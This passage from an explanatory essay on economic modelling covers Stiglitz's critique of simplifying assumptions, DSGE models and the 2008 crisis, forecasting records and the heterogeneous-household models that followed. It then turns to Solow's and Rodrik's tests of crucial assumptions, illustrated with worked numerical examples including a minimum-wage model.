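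Stiglitz's first example from economics fits this second route. For a long time economists left cash flow out of their equations for business investment. Under their theory, a firm should build a factory that returns 8 per cent whenever it can borrow at 5, whether or not it has money in the bank. Studies going back to 1957 suggested that cash mattered, but Stiglitz says economists dismissed the effect because their theory ruled it out. Then theorists worked out what happens when lenders cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones. If the bank demands 10 per cent from a firm it cannot judge, the firm will build the factory only if it can pay for it out of its own earnings. Economists now had a reason to expect the effect, and Stiglitz says a vast literature went on to confirm it.

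Stiglitz helped to create the new theory, so he is not a neutral historian of its success. The evidence is also harder to interpret than he suggests, because firms with plenty of cash often have products that are selling well and would want to invest more anyway. But if he has the order of events right, economists did not find the early data persuasive until a rival theory explained them.

### Essential to the problem

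Stiglitz then says that because every model simplifies, leaving out some aspect of reality is a fault only if that aspect is "essential to understanding the problem at hand, including the policy responses". He treats "simplification" and "idealization" as the same thing, and his examples include false assumptions as well as omissions, so the criterion has to cover both.

His simplest example is unemployment. In a model where the labour market "clears", wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. Nobody is unemployed, so employment can fall only if people choose to work less. A government can't use such a model to learn how to help people find work, because it has no job seekers. Stiglitz had criticised instantaneous market clearing as an ad hoc assumption long before the crisis, in *Methodological Issues and the New Keynesian Economics* (1992).

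In the lecture he says it makes little sense even to "begin" with a model like this if the subject is unemployment. This rules out the defence that market clearing is a heuristic assumption in Musgrave's sense, which economists will remove later. Defenders of the standard macroeconomic models had promised to add the missing complexities over time. Stiglitz compares them to followers of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Those astronomers could keep adding circles to the planets' orbits, but their starting assumption was wrong.

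Stiglitz is much more tolerant of models in which the world lasts for only two or three periods. Nobody believes this, but an endless future can make the mathematics so difficult that there is no room for complexities that matter more. In a simple model of a bank run, for example, 100 people each deposit $100 in the first period, and the bank lends out all the money until the third. If everyone asks for their money in the second period, the bank has to sell the loans for 70 cents on the dollar and can repay only the first 70 people in the queue, so anyone who expects the others to run has good reason to run first. A fourth period would add little to this explanation, but the model could not explain the run without the depositors' fear of one another.

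A model that covers a longer time span is not always more realistic, either. Many macroeconomic models avoid a final period by assuming that people live forever, and Stiglitz objects that these people have no life cycle. They never retire, so economists cannot use these models to study how low interest rates affect pensioners.

Another of his examples is the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula for how output *Y* depends on capital *K* and labour *L*. One version is

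*Y* = *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6.

Under the formula, if firms compete and pay each worker what the last one hired adds to output, wages are always 60 per cent of income. Doubling the capital raises both output and wages by 32 per cent, so labour's share doesn't change. A fixed share may do no harm in a study of long-run growth. But suppose workers spend 90 cents of every dollar they receive and owners spend 50. If labour's share of a $100 income falls from 60 per cent to 55, total spending falls from $74 to $72, and firms sell less. An economist who starts from the formula has ruled out this cause of a slump in advance. Stiglitz adds that labour's share has changed a great deal, so the formula also describes recent history badly.

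### The Dixit–Stiglitz model

Stiglitz also criticises what other economists have done with a model of his own. In *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), Dixit and Stiglitz asked whether a market supplies the right number of different products. If each product has a set-up cost, making fewer kinds in larger quantities saves resources, but buyers lose variety. Earlier economists had noticed that competing brands could each produce more cheaply on a larger scale, and concluded that such markets have too many firms. In *Monopolistic competition, the Dixit–Stiglitz model, and economic analysis* (2017), Stiglitz says these economists ignored the value people place on variety, which is why the brands had customers.

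Dixit and Stiglitz simplified heavily to get an answer. In their basic model, every product in the group costs the same to make, and any two are equally good substitutes, so strawberry jam is no closer to raspberry jam than to lime marmalade. They called this assumption restrictive. They also assumed that demand has a constant elasticity, ignored the distribution of income, and assumed so many firms that none could affect the group as a whole. These simplifications let them combine all the brands into a single group with one price index. This avoids Friedman's objection that once every brand is a separate product, the theory has no industry to study.

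To see how the model works, suppose each kind of jam costs $1,000 a year to set up and then $4 a jar to make, and the elasticity of demand is 5. By the formula that Mongin wanted Heflebower to test, the margin is a fifth of the price, so a jar sells for $5. A firm makes $1 a jar and has to sell 1,000 jars to cover its set-up cost. If households always spend $100,000 a year on jam, they buy 20,000 jars, which is enough for 20 firms.

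Would households be better off with some other number? With this elasticity, the value of the jam to them is proportional to the number of jars multiplied by the fourth root of the number of kinds. The table compares three cases in which every firm exactly covers its costs:

| Kinds of jam | Price per jar | Jars sold | Value to households (20 kinds = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.44 | 22,500 | 95 |
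| 20 | $5.00 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 40 | $6.67 | 15,000 | 89 |

The market ends up with 20 kinds, which is also the best number unless the government subsidises the firms. Dixit and Stiglitz called this "a rather surprising case".

The result depends on assuming a constant elasticity. A firm considers the revenue it can collect, but society also gains the consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond the price. A constant elasticity happens to keep the two in proportion. When Dixit and Stiglitz let the elasticity vary, the market could have too many firms or too few, and when they let the products differ, it could supply the wrong ones. If a few people love opera intensely, it may be worth staging even though ticket sales would not cover its costs, so they expected markets to be biased against opera and in favour of football.

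Stiglitz rejects using the model to argue that markets are efficient. He says in the lecture that he and Dixit chose their demand function as a benchmark for studying the trade-off between variety and scale, and that the better interpretation was that the market is "almost surely inefficient". The 1977 paper mostly supports his account. But it calls constant elasticity "the central case" and was written to challenge the belief that markets produce too much variety, so it is easy to see how readers concluded that markets are efficient. The model has been widely used, and Thisse and Ushchev (2016) report that many scholars regard it as virtually *the* model of monopolistic competition, a status that has made it the kind of frame Stiglitz warned about.

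Looking back after forty years, Stiglitz advised economists who build on the model to take a finding that the market is efficient "with a grain of salt", though a finding that it is inefficient can be useful. This is reasonable because the benchmark is efficient by construction, apart from the missing subsidies. Any further inefficiency must come from something the economist has added, while a finding of efficiency may simply follow from the benchmark's own assumptions. Other ways of modelling variety also give different answers. The market has too many firms if products differ along a single line, like shops on a street, but too few in one version where they differ in more than four respects.

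### All of the predictions

Stiglitz says in the lecture, "Prediction is the test of a scientific theory," and Friedman held the same view. They also agree that a model has to suit its purpose. Stiglitz sees little sense in striving for a single model when economists want models for different things, and Friedman makes the same point with his cigarette example. But Friedman counted only predictions about the class of phenomena a theory was designed to explain, while Stiglitz says that "it is all the predictions of the model that need to be tested".

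Stiglitz calls models blinders while attacking as-if modelling. In the standard macroeconomic models, households decide how much to work and save by solving problems that most people could not solve, and the usual defence is that they behave as if they could. Stiglitz objects that the models' implications for individual behaviour often conflict with the evidence, and that economists concentrated on the facts that fitted the models and ignored the others. He also doesn't trust competition to make the as-if claim true, and remarks in a footnote that takeovers and evolutionary processes often don't work, at least in the time that matters.

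His main illustration is labour supply. Employment varies a lot over the business cycle, while real wages change little. If there is no unemployment and everyone works as much as they want at the going wage, people must be very sensitive to small changes in pay. For example, using invented numbers, if employment falls by 4 per cent when wages fall by 1 per cent, the elasticity of labour supply is 4. But Stiglitz says that studies of individual workers show they respond very little to pay. If their elasticity is 0.25, wages would have to fall by 16 per cent to produce the same drop in employment.

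Friedman could answer that the model is meant to explain total employment and does so. How individual workers respond to a pay rise would lie outside the phenomena it is meant to explain, just as whether leaves know mathematics lies outside those his leaf example is meant to explain. But economists use the same elasticity for other questions. If a new tax reduces take-home pay by 10 per cent, an elasticity of 4 implies that people will work about 40 per cent less, and an elasticity of 0.25 implies 2.5 per cent. A finance minister who trusted the first figure because the model had tracked employment through several recessions would be making the same mistake as the buyer in Hausman's example who judges a used car by a test drive alone.

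Macroeconomists had noticed the problem themselves. Stiglitz cites models, including Hansen's from 1985, in which people mainly move into and out of work instead of adjusting their hours. Total employment can then respond strongly to wages even if people with jobs barely change their hours. He concedes that defenders of the standard approach can replace any faulty part with a more reasonable one. He is more worried about the parts they choose to make the mathematics easier. Quoting the economist Anton Korinek, he says that these choices tend to favour special cases in which markets are stable and efficient, so that key questions are "in effect, answered by assumption".

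If testing all of a model's predictions meant rejecting it whenever one failed, economists would have to reject every model with a false assumption, as Samuelson's argument about the three sets shows. That would include the Dixit–Stiglitz model. Stiglitz himself says that the predictions of constant-elasticity functions are typically refuted. Many models that use them imply, for instance, that rich and poor people hold the same mix of assets. This is harmless in a study of jam but disastrous in a study of how people deal with risk, and he asks only that economists use the functions with "extreme caution" when studying risk. So the sensible reading is that economists should test everything a model implies and use the failures to find out where it is unsafe. Friedman shared that aim but discouraged economists from using some of the evidence.

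### Who decides what is essential?

Stiglitz does not say how to recognise an essential omission. He writes that the central challenge is to identify the "salient aspects" of the economy, and adds that this is where macroeconomists begin to differ. He calls modelling "the art and science of selecting" which complexities to include. A critic can therefore call almost anything a model lacks essential, and the modeller can deny it.

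Some of his examples, though, require little judgement. An economist can see before collecting any data that a model without unemployed people cannot explain unemployment. The Cobb–Douglas formula itself shows that labour's share will not change, although it takes evidence to show that the share matters for total spending. Cash flow was a harder case, because economists ignored it for a reason that seemed good at the time, and it took both data and a new theory to show that they were wrong. So economists can sometimes know beforehand that a model leaves out something essential, and in other cases they have to put the missing thing back and see what changes, which is still more guidance than Friedman gave.

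Stiglitz has kept making the same complaint. In *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong*, he calls it a "cop-out" to put money into the utility function, which means assuming that people like having money the way they like having food. This assumption gives people in the model a reason to hold money without the economist having to explain what they need it for.

Stiglitz put the general point most bluntly in The American Prospect (2023), writing that there is nothing wrong with simplification but that "often, the simplification determines the answer". His example was the American corporate tax cut of 2017, whose supporters, he said, used models that treated the tax as a tax on capital, so cutting it was bound to encourage investment. But firms can deduct what they spend on equipment. Suppose a firm deducts the whole cost of a $100 machine, which will bring in $108 a year later and then wear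 out. When the tax rate is 35 per cent, the deduction saves the firm $35, so the machine costs it $65, and it keeps $70.20 of the proceeds. When the rate is 21 per cent, the machine costs $79 and the firm keeps $85.32. The return is 8 per cent both times, so the lower rate gives the firm no new reason to buy the machine, but an economist who leaves out the deduction will conclude that it does.

Stiglitz says he predicted little extra investment and that the money went into share buybacks and dividends instead. That is his own view, and economists still dispute the law's effects. The law changed the deductions as well as the rate, so what happened afterwards is not a clean test. The omission was easy to spot in advance, because the deductions were in the tax code.

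By this time he had also changed his explanation of why economists leave out essential things. In the lecture he blamed the frame through which they see the world, but in the article he suspected that forgetting the deduction was "not an innocent mistake", because corporate interests were using the models to sell the tax cut. Blinders can explain how an honest economist overlooks something, but not why someone would build a model to reach a predetermined conclusion. A reader can't tell which happened from the equations alone, because they would look the same in both cases.

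## Did the 2008 crisis show that macroeconomic models left out the wrong things?

Stiglitz gave his lecture on blinders two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and he directed most of it at dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. By 2008 these were the standard models in academic macroeconomics, and central banks had begun to use them. Friedman would judge them by their predictions, and Stiglitz by whether they left out anything essential. Both judgments depend on what the models were for, and their critics and defenders disagree about that.

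### How a DSGE model works

In a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, people plan for the future, random shocks hit the economy, and the model determines output, prices and interest rates together. The classic early DSGE models, from the 1980s, assumed perfect competition everywhere and included only technology shocks. Recessions in these models were efficient responses to bad luck, so government attempts to smooth them out did harm. In *On DSGE Models*, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018) recount how enthusiasm for these models faded, partly because money played no role in them and economists could not use them to study monetary policy.

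Economists then added prices and wages that change only occasionally, which gave monetary policy an effect. They call the result "New Keynesian", but Christiano and colleagues think "Friedmanite" would be just as good a name because, as in Friedman's 1967 address, monetary policy affects output for a while but in the long run affects little besides prices.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers needs only three equations. Let *y* be the percentage by which output differs from normal, *π* the number of points by which inflation differs from its target, and *i* the number of points by which the interest rate differs from its usual level. If everyone expects things to be normal again next year, then

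- *y* = *d* − *i*, because households spend less when interest rates are high;
- *π* = 0.5*y*, because firms raise prices faster when they are busy;
- *i* = 1.5*π*, because the central bank raises interest rates when inflation is high.

The remaining term, *d*, is a random shock to spending. Suppose people become nervous and would spend 3.5 per cent less at the usual interest rate. Output ends up 2 per cent below normal, inflation is 1 point below target, and the central bank cuts its rate by 1.5 points.

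The models that central banks use are much larger. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters built the best-known one, and *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) describes it. The model has seven kinds of shock and 36 parameters that economists estimate from the data. It also uses a variant of the Dixit–Stiglitz model, so Stiglitz was attacking models that contained a simplification of his own. But the shocks still come from outside the model, as in the three equations, so an economist can use it to work out what happens when people become nervous, but not why they become nervous.

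### An economy with one household

Many of these models also have a representative agent, a single household that stands for all households, so the economist doesn't have to track who owns what. Stiglitz argues that this also removes nearly everything that happened in 2008. A single household has nobody to borrow from, so it cannot owe too much or go bankrupt. It cannot know less than the other side of a deal unless it has what Stiglitz calls "acute schizophrenia". When wages fall, it gets the money back as profits, because it also owns the firms. When the government rescues the banks, the household pays as a taxpayer and gains as a shareholder. In a recession it works slightly shorter hours instead of losing its job, which helps explain how the economist Robert Lucas could estimate that recessions do very little harm.

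An economist who looks only at average debt can miss the danger in home loans. Suppose a hundred families each own a house worth $200,000. Eighty of them owe $60,000 and the other twenty owe $180,000, so the average debt is $84,000. If house prices fall by 20 per cent, to $160,000, the average family still has $76,000 of equity. But twenty families now owe $20,000 more than their houses are worth, and their banks may not get their money back. Stiglitz says that some analysts did reassure themselves with average figures before the crisis.

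### Prediction, explanation and policy

Stiglitz argues that the standard models failed at prediction, at explanation and as a guide to policy. He points out that economists who relied on them did not foresee the crisis and then underestimated it. In March 2007, after house prices had started to fall, Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), told Congress that the damage from risky "subprime" mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". In *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong*, Stiglitz makes the stronger charge that the models' core assumptions implied a crisis of that size "couldn't happen".

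This is a more serious complaint, because a crisis refutes a model that rules crises out, but not one that gives them a small chance each year. But it is slightly overstated, since output in the three equations can fall 10 per cent below normal if people suddenly want to spend 17.5 per cent less. The equations don't explain why this would happen, so an economist who estimated the size of the shocks from quiet years would have put the chance of such a fall close to zero.

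Stiglitz objects that the models leave the cause of the crisis unexplained. The crisis was man-made, he says. Banks and households created the housing bubble, and it burst because prices could not rise forever. Treating the bust as an outside shock means giving up on preventing the next one. He finds shocks to technology, a common cause of recessions in these models, especially hard to take seriously. A bad one could be a plague of locusts on a farm, but in a modern industrial economy, he suggests, it would have to be something like an epidemic that made people forget how to produce things.

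Stiglitz says the Fed focused on inflation and let bubbles grow because, in the standard models, low inflation was nearly enough for efficiency and bubbles could not occur. Officials also believed that banks become safer by sharing risks widely. Stiglitz compares this with sending a hundred Ebola patients to fifty states, two to each. As an invented example, suppose ten banks each have $9 of their owners' money to absorb losses. If one bank bears a $30 loss alone, it fails, but if all ten share the loss equally, each loses $3 and survives. If one bank bears a $100 loss alone, only that bank fails, but if all ten share it equally, each loses $10 and they all fail.

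The charge about policy is the hardest to prove, because officials may have held these beliefs for other reasons. Alan Greenspan, who ran the Fed until 2006, told Congress in 2008 that he had trusted lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders. People trusted self-interest in this way long before DSGE models existed, and Greenspan might have done so without them.

### Bernanke's defence

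In *Implications of the Financial Crisis for Economics*, Bernanke (2010) responds to critics who wanted to rebuild the subject. He argues that the crisis was mainly a failure of economic engineering and economic management, rather than of economic science. Economic science studies how economies behave, engineering designs things like banking regulations, and management runs them from day to day. He illustrates the distinction with AIDS. Twenty years earlier, patients had died mostly because scientists did not understand the disease well enough, but by 2010 the more likely cause was a shortage of money or trained staff.

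His best evidence is that economists had understood bank runs for two centuries. Henry Thornton wrote about them in 1802, and in 1873 Walter Bagehot advised central banks to lend freely in a panic to solvent institutions that could offer good security. The Fed did this in 2008. But almost everyone had missed that a run could happen outside ordinary banks. Investment banks, money market funds and similar firms were doing the work of banks without the same safeguards. These "shadow banks" relied on short-term loans, and some types of loan had grown sharply. Securities dealers, for example, owed two and a half times as much on one type as they had four years before.

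Stiglitz answers that this may be true of economics as a whole but not of the models that guided policy. He agrees that officials should have known about the bad incentives in banking, but says the standard models did not include them. The two men disagree less than it seems. Most of Bernanke's examples come from the study of banking and from information economics, Stiglitz's field. Bernanke also concedes that the standard macroeconomic models did not predict the crisis and that economists could not easily fit financial instability into them.

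He still defends the models, saying that a model is useful "only in the context for which" economists design it. These models were designed for normal times, including ordinary recessions, and he thinks they helped keep inflation low for two decades. In Musgrave's terms this is a domain assumption, meaning that the models apply only where there is no serious financial instability. *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* replies to such arguments by asking what we would think of a doctor who told a seriously ill patient, "I only deal with colds".

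A model that works only when the financial system is stable is acceptable if its users can tell when that condition holds. In March 2007 the Fed could not tell whether the system was about to break down, and the models were no help. Friedman's cigarette example also fails to explain how to tell when a model applies.

### Repairing the models

Christiano and colleagues also admit that DSGE models gave no warning, but they say that nearly all academics, regulators and bankers missed the growth of shadow banking too. They give two reasons why modellers had paid little attention to finance. First, post-war recessions in America and western Europe did not seem to have much to do with it, and the stock market crash of 1987 and the end of the technology boom in 2001 had only minor effects on output. Second, economists had built models that included financial troubles, including one of the most influential,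 which Bernanke helped develop, and found that they behaved much like models without them.

The omission was not careless. Economists had added the missing element back to their models, seen little change and left it out again, which is the right way to check a negligibility assumption. Their mistake was to check it only against decades when the financial system had held together. Like Hausman's test drive, the check covered only easy conditions, so it could not show how the models would perform in a crisis.

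Since the crisis, modellers have added what was missing. Christiano and colleagues use an example to illustrate one of the results, a model by Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki. Shadow banks own assets worth $120 and owe $100 in short-term loans, which they have to keep renewing. If all the lenders refuse to renew at once, the banks must sell everything in a hurry to buyers who know little about the assets. If this takes $15 off the value, the assets still bring in $105, which covers the debts, so lenders have no reason to panic. Then a fall in house prices reduces the assets to $110. The banks are still solvent, but a hurried sale would raise only $95, less than they owe, so a run can now start, just as it can among an ordinary bank's depositors.

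This answers part of Stiglitz's charge about explanation, because it shows how a moderate shock can do enormous damage. It does not explain the housing bubble, and Christiano and colleagues say such models are "still in their infancy". For instance, people in the model know the probability of a crisis, but real crises are so rare that hardly anyone could know it.

Putting finance back into the models has also changed economists' account of ordinary recessions. In one study without stock prices, shocks to the technology for making new machines and buildings explained about half of the fluctuations in American output. When Christiano and two co-authors added financial data, that figure fell to 13 per cent, because a shock that makes capital scarce raises stock prices in the model, while in real recessions they fall. Changes in lenders' views of how risky firms are explained 60 per cent. These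 estimates come from one model, but if they are roughly right, economists had been blaming the wrong cause in normal times too, which weakens Bernanke's defence that the models suited those times.

Christiano and colleagues are much harsher about the 2017 version of Stiglitz's article, calling his criticisms "not informed". Stiglitz had written that DSGE economists seem to treat a representative agent who can borrow freely as "a religious tenet". Christiano and colleagues list earlier models in which some households cannot borrow, lenders charge risky firms more, or families borrow against their homes. These examples refute the sweeping version of his claim, but they do not show that such features mattered in the models central banks relied on. Christiano and colleagues themselves say that modellers had emphasised other things. In a footnote to *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong*, Stiglitz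 acknowledges that some versions may have tried to address one or another of his concerns, but says he has no room to explain why they fail. This leaves a large gap in his argument.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that the next generation of models will predict the next crisis. This is reasonable if they mean predicting the date, because a run depends on what lenders expect of one another, and that can change overnight. But an economist with the right model could have known that a hurried sale would raise $95 rather than $105, and that a run had therefore become possible. Shadow banks were essential, in Stiglitz's sense, for showing this, and the models before 2008 did not include them.

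Stiglitz's deeper objection is that economists started in the wrong place, which is why he compares them with Ptolemy's followers. He says DSGE modellers begin with perfectly competitive markets and look for the smallest change that will make the model fit the data. He would begin instead with people who know different things, banks that ration credit and firms that cannot easily raise money. He thinks the theories of consumption, investment, expectations and finance in DSGE models are each too flawed to build on.

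The model of runs on shadow banks counts against this, since Gertler and Kiyotaki built it within the DSGE tradition. But they built it after the crisis, which supports Stiglitz. Economists who look for the smallest change that fits the data will add a cause only after it has done visible damage.

### The forecasting record

Friedman would have wanted to see the models' predictions. Edge and Gürkaynak compared the Smets–Wouters model's forecasts with those of a statistical model and the Fed staff. The statistical model extrapolates from past patterns in the same seven data series and contains almost no economic theory, while the staff forecast relies heavily on judgement. The forecasts were made between 1992 and 2004. To make the comparison fair, Edge and Gürkaynak gave the two models only the data available on the day of each staff forecast and re-estimated them each time.

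By the usual measure of average error, the DSGE model was as good as its rivals and often better. Edge and Gürkaynak then asked how good that was. The table gives the share of the actual variation in inflation and growth that each forecast accounted for:

| | Inflation, current quarter | Inflation, next quarter | Growth, current quarter | Growth, next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 13% | 0% | 8% | 9% |
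| Statistical model | 17% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fed staff | 48% | 8% | 13% | 1% |

Apart from the staff's estimate of inflation in the quarter already under way, all of these are very poor. If the DSGE model forecast inflation of 2 per cent for a year and a half ahead, the true figure could easily have been anything from about 0.2 to 3.8. Someone who had simply predicted the average for the whole period every time would have done about as well. (Nobody could have known that average in advance, so the comparison is a little hard on the forecasters.)

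Edge and Gürkaynak do not conclude that the model is bad. The DSGE model itself implies that inflation should be hard to forecast under a good central bank. Such a bank acts like a good thermostat, which keeps a room at nearly the same temperature and leaves only small changes that are hard to predict. If the bank in the three equations reacts ten times as strongly, so that *i* = 15*π*, the shock that lowered inflation by 1 point lowers it by only 0.2. But a model that treats inflation as a constant plus random noise also implies that inflation should be hard to forecast, so these forecasts cannot show which model is right.

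This is awkward for Friedman because his test could not separate good models from bad ones in quiet years, when there was so little to predict. *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* argues that economists should judge a model mainly by how it performs in deep downturns, since it matters little whether the economy grows by 3.1 or 3.2 per cent.

Almost all forecasters, however, missed the downturn of 2007–2009. Edge and Gürkaynak compared the DSGE model's forecasts with the average forecast of about 50 banks, companies and consulting firms. A year ahead, the two were similar, and both missed first the recession and then its severity. As each quarter approached, the private forecasters used news and monthly figures to correct their forecasts. The DSGE model's forecasts improved much less because it used only quarterly data.

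It also forecast interest rates far below zero, because it set no lower limit on them. The three equations show why this omission mattered. Suppose the usual interest rate is 2 per cent and people want to spend 7 per cent less. In the equations, the central bank cuts its rate by 3 points, to minus 1 per cent, and output falls by 4 per cent. If the rate cannot go below zero, the bank can cut by only 2 points and output falls by 5 per cent.

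The floor changes the advice on public spending as well. In the three equations, extra spending worth 1 per cent of output normally raises output by only 0.57 per cent, because the central bank raises interest rates in response. At the floor it doesn't raise them, so output rises by the full 1 per cent. In a larger model that Christiano and colleagues describe, the gain at the floor is well over 1 per cent, because higher expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms. An economist who left out the floor would have greatly understated the effect of such spending when advising governments in 2009.

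After the crisis, some modellers added finance to their models. Christiano and colleagues report that a DSGE model at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which includes financial troubles, forecast the slow recovery better than the Fed's own policymakers did. Its builders attribute this to the financial part. This is the kind of evidence Friedman asked for, since he judged models by their predictions, but it comes from a single recovery.

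### Unequal households

Adding unequal households has changed what economists think happens when a central bank cuts interest rates. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, distinguish two ways in which a cut raises spending. The direct effects would occur even if nobody's pay changed, mainly because people save less when saving earns less. The indirect effects come through jobs and wages. When some people spend more, firms hire, and the workers they hire have more to spend. (HANK stands for "heterogeneous agent New Keynesian". The older models, with one household, are RANK.)

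The balance between the two depends on how much of any extra income people spend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cut leads savers to spend $10 billion more, which becomes other people's income. The representative household plans over an endless future, so it spends little of a temporary gain right away. If it spends 2 cents of each extra dollar now, further rounds of spending add only $0.2 billion. If people spend 60 cents, further rounds add $15 billion, which is more than the $10 billion the cut added directly.

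Real households differ greatly from the representative one. Studies of small one-off government payments find people spend about 25 cents of each dollar within three months, and those with little cash spend the most. Between a quarter and a third of American households have almost no money they can get at quickly. Some are quite wealthy, but their wealth is in houses or pensions. Households with so little ready money hardly react to a small change in interest rates, because they have no savings to run down and can borrow only at high cost, but they react strongly to a change in pay.

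Kaplan and colleagues built a model with such households in it and found that the indirect effects far outweigh the direct ones. In a model with a representative agent, the direct effects account for nearly all of the total effect. They also stay large in a simpler model that only divides the population into savers and people who spend everything they earn. Another simpler model, which gives everyone a single kind of wealth and matches it to the cash people really hold, leaves out more than 95 per cent of the wealth in the economy.

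An economist who looked only at total spending could easily have missed all this, because total spending can respond strongly to interest rates in both models. Kaplan and colleagues cite a special case, worked out by Iván Werning, in which inequality does not affect the total. Assuming one household might then be acceptable for forecasting total spending, but it is a bad simplification for choosing a policy. In the simplest model with one household, an interest rate cut of 1 percentage point for two years raises spending today as much as a cut of 2 points for one year, because only the sum of the cuts over time matters. With unequal households, the larger, shorter cut can raise spending more, because it quickly reduces what the government pays on its debt, and the government can pass the saving on to people who will spend it. The central bank therefore needs to know what the finance ministry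 will do with the money, which makes no difference in the older model.

### The inflation of 2021–2023

A few years later central banks made large forecasting errors of a different kind. In August 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 4 per cent, but it reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. In December 2021 the Fed's policymakers typically expected American inflation of 2.6 per cent for 2022, and the outcome was nearly 6 per cent. The European Central Bank's staff expected 3.2 per cent for the euro area that year, and the outcome was 8.4 per cent.

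These errors are weaker evidence about the choice of model than the crisis was. Much of the rise in European inflation came from the price of gas, which soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and no model of household spending could have predicted the invasion. But central banks also expected inflation to fade sooner than it did. In 2023 Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard traced most of the early surge in America to energy prices, food prices and shortages of particular goods such as cars. They found that the shortage of workers mattered more later, because its effects on wages last longer. In the three equations, inflation depends only on how busy firms are in general, so a shortage of microchips could enter only as another outside shock.

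The Bank of England asked Bernanke, who had left the Fed in 2014, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report found that the Bank's forecasts had become much worse, but so had those of other central banks and private forecasters. He also said that COMPASS, the DSGE model at the centre of the Bank's system, had significant shortcomings, and recommended that the Bank replace it or at least thoroughly overhaul it. Although he had defended the standard models in 2010, he now wanted one of them rebuilt, for reasons that had little to do with banking crises.

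Central banks still use DSGE models, but they do not rely on them alone. The New York Fed was still publishing forecasts from its own DSGE model in 2025. The Fed's staff in Washington also use FRB/US, a large model in which economists can drop the assumption that everyone forecasts the future correctly. The European Central Bank has both a DSGE model with a financial sector and a looser model that its economists fit more closely to the data. Bernanke also advised the Bank of England to publish alternative scenarios along with its main forecast. In May 2025 the Bank published two such scenarios, one in which households stayed cautious and spent less, and another in which inflation was more persistent.

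## Would the conclusion survive a different assumption?

Each of the Bank of England's scenarios changed an assumption behind the main forecast, so readers could see how much the forecast depended on it. Economists can test any model this way, and they can test a simple one with pencil and paper before collecting any data.

Robert Solow recommended such a test three years after Friedman's essay, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). He wrote that all theory depends on assumptions "which are not quite true", and that the art is to simplify in such a way that "the final results are not very sensitive". He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and he wanted crucial assumptions to be reasonably realistic. The same assumption can be crucial in one theory and not in another. David Ricardo could ignore transport costs when he explained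 why countries trade, but they were essential to Johann von Thünen's explanation of why farmers near a town grow different crops from farmers far away.

Solow challenged the growth theory of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which an economy avoids lasting unemployment or idle machinery only by luck. They assumed that firms use capital and labour in fixed proportions. Suppose it takes $4 of capital to produce $1 of output a year, and people save 12 per cent of their income, with all savings going into new capital. Capital then grows by 12 ÷ 4 = 3 per cent a year. If the workforce also grows by 3 per cent, everyone can have a job. But if saving falls to 8 per cent, capital grows by only 2 per cent a year. The extra workers have no machines to work with, and after ten years about 9 per cent of the workforce is unemployed.

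Solow kept the other assumptions but let firms use more workers per machine when labour becomes cheap relative to capital. With the Cobb–Douglas formula that Stiglitz criticised, the economy then adjusts until capital is only 8 ÷ 3 = 2.67 times yearly output, when capital again grows by 3 per cent a year. Output per worker is 24 per cent lower, but everyone has a job. The assumption of fixed proportions was therefore crucial to Harrod and Domar's conclusion.

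Solow's opening remarks sound casual, but *The Artifact and the Experimental Report* points out that they helped him dismiss the rival approach. His own model can be put to the same test. He assumed that wages adjust to maintain full employment, and only briefly considered what happens if wages don't adjust. He therefore showed only that an economy with flexible production methods and flexible wages can grow without mounting unemployment, not that real economies do.

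The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik revived the idea in *Economics Rules* (2015), using the term "critical" assumptions. *A plea for realistic assumptions in economic modelling* (Ivarola, 2018) quotes his definition, under which an assumption is critical if changing it "in an arguably more realistic direction" would make a substantive difference to the conclusion. The change must be toward realism because an unrealistic enough assumption will overturn almost any result. For example, assuming that nobody eats bread would change the wheat model's price of $6, but that is no reason to doubt the original result.

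On his blog, Hansen (2016) quotes a passage that describes Rodrik's approach as a more sophisticated restatement of Friedman's. Rodrik shares Friedman's tolerance of unrealistic assumptions in general. But Friedman held that only a theory's predictions can show whether its assumptions are good enough. Rodrik wants economists to identify the assumptions a conclusion depends on and check whether they are realistic, and economists can start doing both before they know whether the prediction is right.

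### A minimum wage with many employers and with one

According to a review published by the Cato Institute, one of the examples in Rodrik's book is whether a minimum wage destroys jobs. Suppose *L* thousand people in a town have jobs. One more worker would add 20 − *L* dollars an hour to the value of output. This marginal product of labour falls as employment rises because firms fill the most productive jobs first. Employers have to offer 4 + *L* dollars an hour to attract *L* thousand workers.

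If the town has many employers, each is too small to affect the wage, and each hires until the marginal product has fallen to the wage. So

20 − *L* = 4 + *L*,

which gives employment of 8 thousand and a wage of $12. Now the government sets a minimum wage of $14. Firms hire until 20 − *L* = 14, so employment falls to 6 thousand. At $14, 10 thousand people want to work, and 4 thousand of them can't find a job.

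A single employer has to consider what a new worker does to everyone else's pay. Its total wage bill is *L*(4 + *L*), or 4*L* + *L*², so one more worker adds 4 + 2*L* to its costs, although that worker receives only 4 + *L*. It hires until

20 − *L* = 4 + 2*L*,

which gives employment of 5.33 thousand and a wage of $9.33. To see why it stops there, suppose it has 5 thousand workers at $9 an hour and considers hiring another thousand. It would have to pay all 6 thousand $10, so its wage bill would rise from $45,000 an hour to $60,000. The new workers would produce only $14,500.

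With a minimum wage of $14, the same thousand workers cost $14,000, because the employer already has to pay everyone else $14. The employer now gains by hiring them and stops hiring where 20 − *L* = 14, so employment rises from 5.33 thousand to 6 thousand.

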